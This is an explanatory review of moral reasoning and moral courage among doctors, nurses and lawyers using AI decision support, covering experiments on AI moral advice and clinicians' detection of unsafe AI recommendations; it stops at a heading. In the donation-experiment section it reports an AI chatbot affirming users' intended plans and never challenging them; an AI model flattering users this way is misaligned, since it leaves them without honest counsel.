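# Moral reasoning and moral courage in AI-assisted medicine and law

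## What are moral reasoning and moral courage, and where does AI enter a professional's decision?

Doctors, nurses, judges and lawyers increasingly work with decision support, which is software that gives them an alert, score, recommendation or draft but leaves the decision to them. They can follow the output or override it, which means deciding against, changing or dismissing it, and they remain answerable for the decision either way. Doing this well takes moral reasoning, which is figuring out what one ought to do when duties, interests or values conflict. Sometimes it also takes moral courage, which is acting on a considered moral judgement despite a personal risk such as blame, discipline or lost standing.

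Adam Hart, a nurse for 14 years at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada, described one such decision in Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* (2026). A few years earlier, he was helping in the emergency department when an ambulance brought in an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure. While he listened to the ambulance report, the hospital's AI system flagged her for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection that needs early treatment. The charge nurse, who runs the shift, told Hart to put her in a room immediately, take her vital signs and start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required. Hart examined the woman and saw a dialysis catheter below her collarbone. Her kidneys were failing, and he warned that the usual large volume of fluid might be more than her body could handle and collect in her lungs. The charge nurse pointed to the alert and repeated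 the order. Hart refused. A physician who overheard the argument ordered dopamine, which raises blood pressure without requiring a large volume of fluid.

This is Hart's own account. The hospital would not comment on a specific case, but said that AI supports its care teams' judgement and does not supersede it. Nobody can know what effect the fluids would have had. The case is still useful because the steps between seeing a problem and acting on it are unusually easy to distinguish.

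### Four components of moral action

The psychologist James Rest divided moral action into four components. A person has to notice that a situation has a moral side (moral sensitivity), work out what to do about it (moral judgement), put that aim ahead of competing ones (moral motivation), and carry it through (moral character and implementation). These names come from *Evaluating Nurse Conscientious Objection* (Zumstein-Shaha, Wocial and colleagues, 2025), which uses the components to assess nurses' refusals on grounds of conscience.

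Seeing the catheter tested Hart's moral sensitivity. The clinical observation became a moral one when he connected it with the order he had just received and realised that he was about to harm the patient. *Learning ethical sensitivity through authentic legal experience*, a study of legal training, treats this kind of noticing, including noticing who may come to harm, as a prerequisite for moral judgement but a separate ability. The sepsis alert made noticing harder because such alerts encourage speed.

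Hart then had to make a judgement. The protocol existed because delay can kill a patient with sepsis, but it was dangerous to give fluid to someone whose kidneys could not clear it. Hart also had some duty to respect the charge nurse's authority. He concluded that the fluids were the greater danger for this patient.

Hart already had his answer when the charge nurse repeated the order. He now had to decide whether to put it ahead of everything else he had reason to care about. *Ethical Challenges and Considerations in Dysphagia Management*, a review of ethics in the care of people with swallowing disorders, lists time constraints, hierarchical decision-making and fear of litigation as the usual pressures competing with such a judgement. If Hart had thought the fluids dangerous but given them anyway to avoid a fight, his moral motivation would have failed despite his sound judgement.

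Hart implemented the decision by refusing, and by continuing to refuse as the conversation escalated. *A Duty to treat?*, a paper on Bangladeshi physicians during COVID-19, describes moral character as "courageous persistence in spite of fatigue or temptations to take the easy way out". Persistence alone would not have been enough here, because the woman still had dangerously low blood pressure and refusing did not treat it. Treating her required a physician with the authority to prescribe, and Hart contributed a reason specific enough for a physician to act on.

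Rest regarded the components as distinct, so a person may be good at one and poor at another. *The emerging trends of healthcare professions' ethics education in recent 10 years* presents them as a sequence, while Zumstein-Shaha and colleagues describe them as interacting, with thought and emotion in each. The interactive view fits the emergency department case better, because the charge nurse's insistence both put pressure on Hart's resolve and gave him a reason to ask himself again whether he was right.

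The scheme also applies to law. Suppose an associate at a law firm is checking a brief drafted by a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on text to answer questions and draft documents. She finds that the draft leaves out a binding precedent against the client. She has to see the omission as a matter of honesty towards the court as well as quality, decide that the precedent must go in, hold to that decision even though the partner wants to file tonight, and then tell the partner.

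### Moral courage and the terms around it

Moral courage belongs mostly to motivation and implementation, but definitions in nursing research also include judgement. *Validation of the Dutch-language version of Nurses' Moral Courage Scale* describes moral courage as doing what is right and good for others, after careful thought, regardless of the threat to oneself. A courageous person may well be afraid. On this view, courage lies between cowardice and rashness, where rashness means acting without thinking.

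Moral courage differs from confidence, which is belief in one's own judgement. Acting on confidence may carry no personal risk. A senior physician whom nobody will question can confidently dismiss an alert without needing any courage. Courage does not require confidence either, since a new nurse may speak up while quite unsure.

Stubbornness is harder to tell apart from moral courage from the outside, since a stubborn nurse and a courageous one both keep refusing. The courageous nurse has thought the decision through before refusing and can still be persuaded to change it. Moral courage always requires weighing the options, including other people's viewpoints, according to *Analysis of graduating nursing students' moral courage in six European countries*. If the charge nurse had answered that the woman's kidneys had since recovered, a courageous nurse would have reconsidered.

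*Whistle-blowers* defines whistleblowing as a process in three phases: a health professional suspects or observes wrongdoing such as malpractice, bullying or the theft of medicine, raises it with someone inside or outside the organisation, and may then suffer retaliation. The definition includes raising a concern with a colleague or immediate manager, which is close to what Hart did. But Hart was not reporting wrongdoing, and in Scientific American's account no one acted in bad faith. *Blowing the whistle during the first wave of COVID-19* found that Quebec nurses experienced whistleblowing as an act of moral courage. Decision support is likely to call for smaller acts of courage, such as asking a question or refusing to do something in the middle of a shift.

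Conscientious objection is a closer fit. Zumstein-Shaha and colleagues use the term both for refusals based on personal belief and for objections to other people's actions that a nurse thinks are likely to harm a patient. They add that nurses who object to a directive run a disproportionate personal risk, because those above them in the hierarchy expect them to follow orders. Objecting takes less courage in a team with high psychological safety, the shared belief that members can question, object or admit error without punishment.

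A nurse who gives way against her own judgement may suffer moral distress, the strain of believing she knows the right action but being unable to take it because of some constraint. Moral distress requires moral sensitivity and judgement, so training that improves only those could plausibly increase it. The dysphagia review found plenty on recognising and reasoning about ethical problems in its field, but relatively little on motivation and action. The gap is wider for AI. *From Academic Integrity to Professional Formation in Generative AI–Supported Nursing Education*, a review, found few papers on how nurses develop the courage to challenge algorithmic decision support.

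Researchers also have terms for how people rely on machines. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even when it is wrong. A think tank that the American Nurses Association convened in April 2026 named it as a primary risk to patient safety, according to the trade outlet HIT Consultant. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's output even when it is at least as good as human judgement. Calibrated trust is reliance that matches how reliable the system is for the case at hand. For example, a sepsis alert may deserve a good deal of trust as a warning of infection but very little as a guide to how much fluid a dialysis patient can take.

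These labels are easy to misapply. The charge nurse's insistence looks like automation bias, but the protocol favored the same action as the alert, and one anecdote is not enough to separate their effects. *Why Nurses Intend to Override AI Alerts* uses "algorithm-averse" for a cluster of hospital nurses with a strong intention to override, who also had high alert fatigue, elevated moral distress, low psychological safety and disturbed sleep. The study recorded stated intentions at a single point in time. It does not establish whether the alerts these nurses meant to override were worth following, so we cannot tell whether the nurses were averse to algorithms or right to override them.

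### What professionals now have on the screen

The sepsis flag was an alert, an output that interrupts. Alerts are used mainly in hospitals, and some convey very little. In 2023 UC Davis Health began using the BioButton, a sensor worn on the chest, in its bone marrow transplant unit. Melissa Beebe, a nurse there, told Scientific American that its notifications flagged changes in vital signs without giving specifics, and that she often followed up on alarms without finding a problem. After a pilot of about a year, the hospital chose not to adopt the device, saying its alerts offered no clear advantage over existing monitoring.

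A risk score assigns a number or a category to a person. At Mount Sinai in New York, for example, a tool based on a wound-care nurse's idea predicts which patients are likely to develop bedsores. In law, risk assessment instruments score how likely a defendant is to reoffend or miss court. A recommendation proposes an action. Some court instruments pair the score with a suggestion to release or detain, while in Hart's hospital the protocol provided the recommendation by turning a flag into an order for fluids. A system that adjusts a patient's oxygen flow with little human input, as some newer products are supposed to do, is no longer decision support.

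Clinicians and lawyers use LLMs to answer questions and draft documents. Stanford Medicine's ChatEHR lets clinicians ask questions about a patient's medical record, and other tools turn the conversation during a visit into a clinical note. For legal research and drafting, lawyers use general chatbots such as ChatGPT or LLMs built into established research platforms such as Westlaw.

Most current use is of this last kind. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) covered 1,692 US physicians. It found that 72% had at least one AI application in their practice, up from 48% in 2024. The survey's headline figure of 81% counts awareness of AI in the practice as well as use. The most common use was summarizing research and standards of care, at 39%, while 19% had AI draft replies to patients' messages and only 17% used it for assistive diagnosis.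 In Elsevier's *Clinician of the Future* (2026), 41% of nurses and 57% of doctors used AI for work. According to TechTarget's *Less than half of nurses are using AI, despite interest*, that survey sampled 692 nurses and 2,065 physicians from 118 countries, so the sample for any one country is small.

Lawyers report heavier use, though the surveys differ in what they ask:

- Bloomberg Law's *83% of Lawyers Use AI But Efficiency Gains Lag* (2026) had responses from more than 700 lawyers.
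- Law360's *What Attorneys Really Think About AI* (2026) put weekly use among law-firm attorneys at 70%. The share using AI three or more times a week rose from 27% in 2025 to 47%.
- LexisNexis' *Lawyer preference for AI grounded in legal sources rises to 81%* (2026) gives the highest figure, 94% of 543 legal professionals, with 69% using AI for research and 53% for drafting. LexisNexis sells such tools.
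- ABA Journal's *AI usage among lawyers swells despite little governance and training* reports on a survey by 8am, a software company: nearly 70% used general-purpose AI for work, up from 31% a year earlier, and 42% used tools made for law.
- Mach (2026), in *New survey finds just over half of lawyers who graduated in 2022*, gives the lowest figure, for regular use at work among recent graduates.

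Judges use AI less, and the evidence on them comes from a better sample. *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) surveyed a stratified random sample of 502 of the 1,738 US federal judges in the courts it covered, and 112 responded. Of the respondents, 38.4% had never used any of the listed AI tools in their judicial work, and 22.4% used one weekly or daily. Legal research was the most common purpose, at 30%. These figures are still rough, because only 22.3% of the sample responded and interest in AI may well have affected who answered.

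### How a technical output carries a value choice

An AI summary can affect a moral decision, even though it looks much less morally loaded than a recommendation about treatment or bail, because somebody or something has to decide what goes into it. Ulrich, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Moral Agency Mean for Nurses*, ask what follows when an AI tool decides which of a patient's remarks to a nurse were noteworthy. Suppose the patient said that she dreads going back on a ventilator, and the summary leaves it out. The physician who reads the summary cannot exercise moral sensitivity about a remark it omits. A professional who relies on such summaries for years might also get worse at noticing such remarks unaided. This is called moral deskilling, the decline through lack of practice of the ability to notice and weigh moral considerations.

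With an alert, the value choice sits in a number. Suppose the software estimates the probability *p* that a patient has sepsis, and the hospital has to choose the threshold *t* at which the flag fires. Let *M* be the harm of missing a true case and *F* the harm of a false alarm. Staying silent has an expected harm of *p* × *M*, and firing has an expected harm of (1 − *p*) × *F*. Firing is the better choice whenever *p* is above

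*t* = *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If a missed case is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 5%, and 19 out of 20 patients at that threshold will not have sepsis. If a missed case is four times as bad, the threshold is 20%. Patient data can show developers how well *p* predicts sepsis, but it can't give them the ratio of *M* to *F*, which is a judgement about how much different harms matter.

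*F* is easy to set too low because much of the harm falls on patients other than the one with the alert. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at Kaiser Permanente in Modesto, California, estimated that roughly half the alerts from a central monitoring team were false positives, Scientific American reported. Hospital policy requires bedside staff to evaluate each alert, which pulls nurses away from patients already known to be at high risk. Kaiser said that it tests its systems rigorously and that decisions remain with care teams. By the formula, one false alarm in two is not excessive in itself, and a hospital that is very concerned about missed cases should accept more. Mitchell's complaint is better read as a reason to include in *F* the harm to patients who wait and the loss of colleagues' trust in the next alert.

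The line between "low" and "high" risk in a court instrument has the same structure. Here *F* is the harm of detaining someone who would have returned to court and committed no offense, and *M* is the harm of releasing someone who goes on to offend. A judge who would weigh those harms differently from the instrument's designers disagrees with them about justice, and better statistics would not resolve that disagreement.

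No alert threshold would have settled Hart's case, because the flag concerned only how likely sepsis was. The order for fluids also assumed that fluids would do this patient more good than harm, and Hart's objection to that assumption holds whether or not she had sepsis. Ulrich and colleagues hold that nurses remain the primary moral agents and justify their decisions when these differ from an AI recommendation. This is reasonable but incomplete, because it places the burden of explanation on the nurse who departs from the recommendation. A nurse who had followed the alert and given the fluids would have owed an explanation too.

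## Does advice from an AI change what people judge to be right?

The sepsis alert in Hart's case estimated a medical risk, and the staff had to answer the moral question themselves. A clinician can ask an LLM a moral question, such as whether to respect a patient's refusal of treatment, and get a recommendation with reasons. Psychologists have tested how such advice affects people's judgement, mostly with members of the public and invented dilemmas. The advice usually shifted their judgement, but it made no clear difference in a recent experiment where the choice involved real money.

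### One-way advice on invented dilemmas

For *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023), Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl asked ChatGPT several times, two weeks after its release, whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. It sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it. The researchers kept three answers of each kind and showed each participant a screenshot of one. Each participant then judged one of two versions of the trolley problem. In the switch version, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless somebody diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In the bridge version, somebody can stop the trolley only by pushing a large stranger in front of it.

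In both versions, people who had read an argument for the sacrifice approved of it more often than people who had read an argument against it. In the bridge version, the majority judgement changed with the advice. The effect was almost the same whether participants knew the advice came from ChatGPT or thought it came from an unnamed moral advisor. Afterwards, 80% said they would have judged the same way without the advice, but the judgements they said they would have made still followed the advice they had read.

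The experiment has two weaknesses. The researchers recruited 1,851 people but, as planned, analysed only the 767 who could correctly name both the advice and its source, so the effect on less attentive readers may well be smaller. There was also no group without advice, so the results show how far apart the two kinds of advice pushed people, but not how far either kind moved them from what they would have judged without it. Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, found in two studies with 1,925 people that ChatGPT's advice influenced decisions about as much as an expert's, although some decisions did not change, particularly those based on negative emotions.

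In *What Should (A)I Do?*, Wolff (2026) ran four studies that varied the dilemmas and the timing of the advice. The first used nine dilemmas about sacrificing people. Deontological advice, to follow a moral rule even when breaking it would bring better results, reliably increased deontological choices. Utilitarian advice, to do whatever has the best overall results, had little effect. In the second study, which used twenty everyday dilemmas, advice to be selfish and advice to be altruistic both influenced people's choices.

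In the third study, participants saw advice from an AI and a human side by side. They mostly followed the advice when the two agreed. When the two conflicted, they went by the content and by how helpful the advice seemed, regardless of its source. In the fourth study, participants made a decision, read the advice, and then decided again. They were much less likely to keep their first choice if the advice opposed it. Wolff found no meaningful difference between AI and human advice in any of the four studies. He suggests that people use advice as a shortcut instead of thinking a dilemma through.

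In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026) used ChatGPT to argue against whatever each participant had just decided about the trolley problem. The 130 participants were students and people aged 65 to 83. About 32% reversed their judgement in the switch version and 37% in the bridge version. Reversal was more common among people who had felt unsure or found the question difficult, but general trust in AI did not predict it. Since nobody judged the dilemmas twice without a counterargument, some of these people may have changed their answer anyway.

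### Distrust and influence

People often say they distrust AI on moral questions but still move towards its advice. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) provides the broadest evidence, summarising a study of 6,896 people in 12 countries. Participants generally trusted human advisors more than AI ones, particularly when the advice was utilitarian. They still tended to adjust their judgements towards the AI's advice, especially when it was deontological, which fits Wolff's first study.

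In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) gave participants LLM-written advice on everyday conflicts between self-interest and altruism, and told them it came from either an LLM or a human philosopher. Participants rated the human as more trustworthy, as in Myers and Everett's earlier *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* (2025). But the advice persuaded them equally well under either label.

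Two further studies by Landes and colleagues looked at why. In one, participants first used an LLM set up to give either sensible or off-topic answers, which had no effect on how persuasive they later found its moral advice. In the other, the LLM gave good reasons, absurd reasons or no reasons for its recommendation. Good reasons were no more persuasive than none, though absurd ones seemed to put people off. The researchers conclude that people defer to each answer as long as it seems good enough. People who change their minds because an LLM recommended something, rather than after weighing a reason, have mostly skipped the moral reasoning.

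People's own accounts don't reliably show which of these happened. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions in a military setting, participants who had a robot advisor often refused to give it any moral credit. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Nobody mentioned following it blindly, and those who agreed with it gave reasons of their own, such as fewer deaths. Those reasons may have been sincere and decisive, but participants in the 2023 ChatGPT experiment also thought their judgements were their own, and they were largely wrong. A hospital would therefore learn little about whether AI advice affects its clinicians from a survey in which they say they distrust AI on ethics.

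Some of the distrust of AI advice is distrust of the idea, and it fades when people read the advice. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, used dilemmas from The Ethicist, a New York Times column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. They split 642 online participants into three groups. Among those who had seen no advice, 72.6% preferred to hear from a human expert rather than an AI. Among those shown both Appiah's advice and GPT-4's with the sources labelled, 53.2% preferred Appiah's. Among those shown both without labels, 46.3% did. These figures measure whose advice people preferred, not whether it changed their moral judgements.

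### How long the effect lasts

Most of these experiments measured judgement right after a single piece of advice. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, followed people for longer. They built two chatbots on GPT-4o, one that argued from deontological principles and one from utilitarian ones. In the first experiment, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed each dilemma with one of the chatbots before judging it, and two weeks after that they judged all 20 alone again.

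The researchers scored each person's deontological and utilitarian leanings separately. In ten of the dilemmas a harmful act brings the best overall result, so the two moral views conflict. In the other ten it does not, and both views reject the act. Let *I* be the share of harmful acts a person rejects in the conflicting set and *C* the share she rejects in the other set. The standard calculation is

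*U* = *C* − *I* and *D* = *I* / (1 − *U*).

The utilitarian score *U* is high for someone who rejects harm only when it does no good. The deontological score *D* estimates how often someone rejects harm when the results don't determine their judgment. A person can raise one score without lowering the other. Someone who rejects nine of ten harms that do no good and five of ten that do some good has *U* = 0.4 and *D* ≈ 0.83.

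In this experiment, each chatbot raised the matching score and left the other roughly unchanged. Right after the conversations, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in deontological leaning and 0.98 in utilitarian leaning, both large differences. Two weeks later, the gaps had narrowed to 0.53 and 0.73. The researchers take this lasting effect as a sign that people had internalised the arguments. Memory could also explain part of it, because participants answered the same 20 dilemmas each time and may have recalled the answers they had settled on with the chatbot.

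It is much less clear whether the effect reached real decisions. In a second experiment, with 274 Americans and a control group that used no chatbot, participants imagined that their local government was considering 11 new policies, including legal euthanasia and mandatory vaccination. They rated how much they agreed with each policy and how likely they were to vote for it. A statistical model indicated that the deontological chatbot lowered support for the policies by raising people's deontological scores. The utilitarian chatbot had no such effect. The study recorded stated intentions about imagined policies and did not observe how anyone voted or acted.

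### When the choice is real

Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, observed a decision with consequences. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided in advance how to split the prize between themselves and the Against Malaria Foundation. The researchers would carry out the winner's decision. Some participants first discussed the split in a live chat with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and some decided without advice. The final sample was 572 people, including the human advisors.

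People rated the AI as much more trustworthy, rational and convincing than the human advisors. The human advisors were other participants, who typed about 65 words per conversation, compared with ChatGPT's 525. This weaker competition may explain why the result seems to contradict the distrust found elsewhere.

Donations averaged £25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 without advice, and none of the differences was statistically significant. This is fairly weak evidence that AI advice has no effect, because the £4.60 gap between the AI group and the group without advice is uncertain enough that a true drop of about £10 would still fit the data.

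This experiment differed in three ways from the ones in which advice influenced people. The choice involved money, the advice came in a conversation, and the AI was not defending a fixed position. Money seems unlikely to be the whole explanation. Maier and colleagues cite an earlier paid experiment in which advice promoting dishonesty made people more dishonest, whether it came from a person or an AI. Conversation does not explain the difference either, since participants in Lyu's experiments had long conversations with their chatbots and were strongly influenced.

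The most plausible explanation is that the AI had no fixed position. When the researchers asked ChatGPT directly how it would split the prize, it gave all £97 to charity all 20 times. When it suggested an amount to a participant, the average was only £36.70, almost the same as human advisors suggested. It affirmed what the participant was doing in 87% of chats, compared with 47% for human advisors, and never openly challenged anyone. Advice adjusted to fit what people already intend gives them little reason to change. This remains an inference, because no experiment has varied money, conversation and the AI's position separately.

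A system that makes a recommendation before the clinician has said anything resembles the one-way experiments, and the main risk is that it pulls her away from her own judgement. If a chatbot hears her plan first, the situation is closer to the donation experiment, and the likelier problem is that it agrees with a bad plan. Her keeping to the plan would not be reassuring in that case, because a good advisor should have led her to change it.

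Some people would welcome an AI that challenges them more. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) let 121 people choose between three AI advisors for everyday dilemmas. The most popular, at 40%, was an advisor that reasoned from the participant's own values but recommended the opposite of what those values seemed to favour. The study recorded which advisor people would ask but not whether they would have taken its advice.

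### What LLMs advise on medical ethics cases

If AI advice can change people's moral judgments, the content of that advice matters, and so does whether another system would have given the same advice. In *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models*, Mitsuyama, Watanabe and colleagues (2026) gave 60 short medical ethics cases to five LLMs, three times each. Each case proposed an action, and the model had to answer yes or no.

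All five models answered 59 of the cases, and they disagreed on 27 of them. The split was four to one in 19 cases and three to two in eight. On average, two models disagreed on about 21% of the cases. Much of this disagreement comes from Llama-3-8B, a small model that endorsed the proposed action in only 17% of its answers, while the others did so in 39% to 44%. It was the lone dissenter in 13 cases. The other four models disagreed among themselves in the remaining 14, or about a quarter of the 59 cases.

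Case 44 shows that whoever buys a hospital's LLM can decide, probably without knowing it, whether a physician receives moral advice at all. The audit's totals with and without this case indicate that it concerned research ethics, that the researchers rated it as medium in difficulty, and that avoiding harm and justice were both at stake. Suppose a physician running a clinical trial faces this case and asks the LLM her hospital has licensed. If it is Claude Sonnet 4.5, she gets a refusal, as the researchers did on all three attempts, and has to work the problem out herself or take it to a colleague or the research ethics committee. Any of the other four models gives her a yes or a no with a reason, and she may well stop there.

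In other cases she would get the opposite advice. In 12 cases, GPT-5, Claude, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 endorsed the proposed action and Llama-3-8B rejected it. In three, Claude endorsed the action and the other four rejected it. Asking the same model again would rarely reveal the disagreement. Llama and Claude never changed an answer across the three runs, and the least stable model, DeepSeek-R1, was consistent on 85% of cases. The models' reported confidence would not help much either, as the median ranged from 0.75 for Claude to 0.95 for Gemini on a scale from 0 to 1.

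Mitsuyama and colleagues did not define correct answers, so we cannot use the audit to judge which model advised well. The cases had a median length of 18 words, and requiring a yes or no may exaggerate disagreement between models that would raise the same considerations in a longer answer. Agreement can also mislead. The researchers checked seven cases in which every model answered no, and in two of them the models' main reasons differed materially.

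*Human-Machine Agreement in Medical Ethics* (Mugu, Carr and colleagues, 2025) compared LLMs with doctors on 44 yes-or-no cases about patient autonomy, written by a Mayo Clinic team. One case asked whether an ambulance crew should take a 79-year-old man with chest pain to hospital when he is fully oriented and refuses. Five physicians from emergency medicine, surgery and radiology answered the cases, and their majority answer was the standard. ChatGPT-4o matched it in 27 cases, LLaMA 3.1 in 26 and Gemini 1.5 in 22, no better than chance. The physicians mostly agreed with one another, and so did the LLMs. A clinician who checked one of these models against another would often have found them agreeing on an answer that most of the physicians rejected.

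The team then reworked the prompts until agreement stopped improving, and the models matched the physicians in 38 to 40 cases. This probably overstates the gain, because they refined the prompts and measured it on the same cases.

One of their examples also raises doubt about what the rewording achieved. A nine-year-old girl breaks her elbow at school, a teacher brings her to the emergency department, and she needs surgery that is not urgent. When asked whether the surgeon could proceed, Gemini said yes, because surgery was in the girl's best interest, and did not mention consent. At the researchers' request, ChatGPT then rewrote the question to ask whether the surgeon had "the necessary consent and authority". Gemini now said no, because a parent or guardian had to consent. Moral sensitivity involves noticing such an issue, but the new question already named it. A surgeon who had not noticed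 the missing consent would have typed the original question, and would have had little reason to ask at all after noticing it.

### How far the results reach professionals

The experiments that measured changes in moral judgement were not designed to study doctors, nurses, lawyers or judges. The ChatGPT trolley experiment and the studies by Landes, Lyu and Maier recruited from online panels of the general public, while Tamura's participants were students and older residents. Wolff and the 12-country study also covered moral decisions in general. The Mayo Clinic test did include five physicians, but they supplied the standard for comparison and never saw the LLMs' answers. The audit of 60 cases tested only models.

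The closest thing to a test with trained people is a pilot study by Meincke and colleagues. Its participants were 17 experts (ethics academics and clergy), 69 MBA students and 100 members of the public. They compared advice from Appiah with advice from GPT-4 without knowing which was which. When they had to choose the more useful of the two, the experts picked GPT-4's advice 55.5% of the time, the MBA students 51.3% and the public 59.6%. Only 11 experts made this comparison, too few to rule out a clear preference for either source. The result suggests that ethical training does not make people dismiss an LLM's advice when they judge it on content alone. It does not show whether the advice would have changed the experts' own minds, and none of them was deciding about a patient or a client.

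The effect may be smaller for professionals. They have codes and case experience to draw on, they answer for the outcome, and in Tamura and colleagues' study, confident people were less likely to change their judgments. But a doctor is most likely to consult an LLM about cases she finds difficult, and people reversed their judgments more often when they found a case difficult. If Wolff is right that advice saves effort, doctors on a busy ward would also be more tempted to rely on it. AI moral advice can probably influence professionals, including those who say they distrust it. The size of the effect is unknown, and the figures from trolley problems are not a sound basis for estimating it.

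## Do doctors and nurses notice when a recommendation is wrong?

Adam Hart could refuse to give the fluids only because he had seen the dialysis catheter and understood what it meant. Even a brave nurse who missed it would have had no reason to object. In experiments, doctors caught most recommendations that were glaringly unsafe. They did worse when the wrong answer looked ordinary, and some abandoned a correct judgement to follow it.

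### Extreme doses in a simulated intensive care unit

In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) tested this with sepsis, the condition in Hart's case. Thirty-eight intensive care physicians each saw six simulated patients in a mock ward at Imperial College London. The patient was a mannequin the physician could examine, with a working monitor, a paper chart and a handover note. A researcher played the bedside nurse.

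For each patient, the physician chose hourly doses of intravenous fluid and of noradrenaline, a drug that raises blood pressure. She also rated her confidence and said whether she wanted a senior colleague's opinion. She then saw the doses an AI system recommended and answered the same questions again. Finally, she said whether she would stop the AI's doses if a machine were about to give them automatically. This last question distinguishes disagreeing with a dose from thinking it dangerous.

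The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves instead of using a real AI system. Each physician saw six, of which four were safe and two were unsafe. The unsafe ones called for far too much or far too little of one or both drugs. One, for example, called for a dramatic increase in noradrenaline for a patient with leaking heart valves and raised blood pressure. The first recommendation was always safe, so that physicians would begin with some trust in the tool.

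Physicians stopped 83% of the 76 unsafe recommendations and 29% of the 152 safe ones. The 92% rejection rate for unsafe advice in the paper's abstract also counts cases where physicians asked for a senior opinion instead of stopping the recommendation. A senior colleague would probably have stopped it, but the experiment did not include that step.

The physicians also stopped 29% of the safe recommendations. If one recommendation in ten were unsafe, physicians who behaved like these would stop about 8 of the 10 unsafe recommendations in every 100 and 26 of the 90 safe ones, so about three in four of the recommendations they stopped would be safe. Stopping some of those might still be reasonable, because nobody knows the best doses for each patient with sepsis, and the physicians' own first choices varied widely.

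Asking for help was an important part of how the juniors coped. Physicians with less than five years in intensive care wanted a second opinion 70% of the time, compared with 28% for their seniors. Juniors stopped or escalated 94% of unsafe recommendations and seniors 91%, not a significant difference. Across all physicians, requests for help rose from 40% before any advice to 57% after unsafe advice. A doctor can ask for help when something seems off, before she has worked out what is wrong. This safeguard depends on having somebody to ask, and Festor and colleagues suggest juniors should perhaps use some tools only where senior advice is available.

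Unsafe advice also changed the doses physicians chose. The average noradrenaline dose shifted by 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute after unsafe advice, compared with 0.01 after safe advice. The physicians most influenced by unsafe advice tended to be those who asked for help.

The screen explained each recommendation by showing how much better the system rated its chosen doses than the alternatives, how it predicted the chosen doses would change the patient's risk of dying, which five patient measurements had counted most, and which three past cases had most influenced the system. Eye-tracking glasses recorded where 19 of the physicians looked. These physicians fixed their gaze on the AI screen 37% more often when the advice was unsafe, but they did not look at the explanations any more often or go back to the monitor or the chart to find out why the advice might be wrong. They probably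 recognised the unsafe doses from what they already knew. The study did not compare physicians with and without explanations, so it cannot show whether the explanations changed any decisions.

In one of each physician's two unsafe cases, the nurse then tried up to three times, following a script, to change the physician's mind. Two of the 38 physicians, both junior, went from stopping the unsafe doses to accepting them. This is a low rate, but the nurse had less authority over the treatment than the physician, whereas the pressure on Hart came from the nurse in charge of his shift.

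Physicians would probably notice fewer wrong recommendations on a real ward. Those in the study had no time pressure and no other patients to look after, and the researchers acknowledge that choosing such extreme doses could make detection look better than it is.

### What the 7% in the pathology experiment counts

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) used a real AI model whose mistakes were harder to see. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate what percentage of the cells in a tissue image were tumour cells. Pathologists make this estimate before genetic testing because a test can miss a mutation if the sample contains too few tumour cells. The experts judged 20 images without the AI, then judged them again two weeks later with the AI's estimate in view. The AI was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

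The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true value, since direct DNA sequencing needs at least that share of tumour cells. They then looked for cases of automation bias in which an expert who had been right alone gave a wrong estimate after seeing a wrong one from the AI. For example, if the true value is 28%, an expert who says 30% alone but 20% after seeing the AI's estimate of 15% has moved from the correct side of the threshold to the wrong one. Experts made this kind of error in 38 of the 560 estimates they gave with AI, or about 7%.

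This kind of error was possible only where the AI was wrong and the expert had first been right, but that rate is based on all 560 estimates. The rate must have been higher among the estimates where the error was possible, so the overall figure is not the chance that an expert will accept a wrong answer. The count also leaves out estimates that the AI pulled far from the truth but not across 25%. However, nobody judged the images a second time without AI, so some of the 38 may be ordinary variation between two estimates made weeks apart.

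Without a time limit, the AI still reduced the average distance from the true value from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7. But 38 estimates crossed the threshold in the wrong direction, while only 29 crossed it in the right direction after correct advice. A tool can therefore make estimates more accurate on average and still worsen more decisions than it improves.

The experts had a ten-second countdown for half of the images in each round. Time pressure did not change how often automation bias occurred, with 19 cases among 280 estimates in each condition. It did seem to make these errors larger, as their average distance from the true value was 19.4 points without the countdown and 27.8 with it.

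A likely reason is that hurried experts moved further towards the AI. If *I* is an expert's estimate alone, *A* the AI's estimate and *F* her final answer, the researchers measured reliance as

*R* = |*F* − *I*| / (|*F* − *A*| + |*F* − *I*|).

*R* is 0 if the expert ignores the AI and 1 if she adopts its number. The expert who went from 30% to 20% after seeing 15% has *R* = 10 / (5 + 10), or about 0.67. Average reliance rose significantly, from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it. When the AI is wrong, moving further towards it makes the error bigger. The evidence on the severity of errors is much weaker, because it rests on 19 errors in each condition and the researchers did not test the difference statistically. A countdown also differs from the usual pressure on a pathologist, which comes from the number of cases waiting.

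### Wrong advice from LLMs

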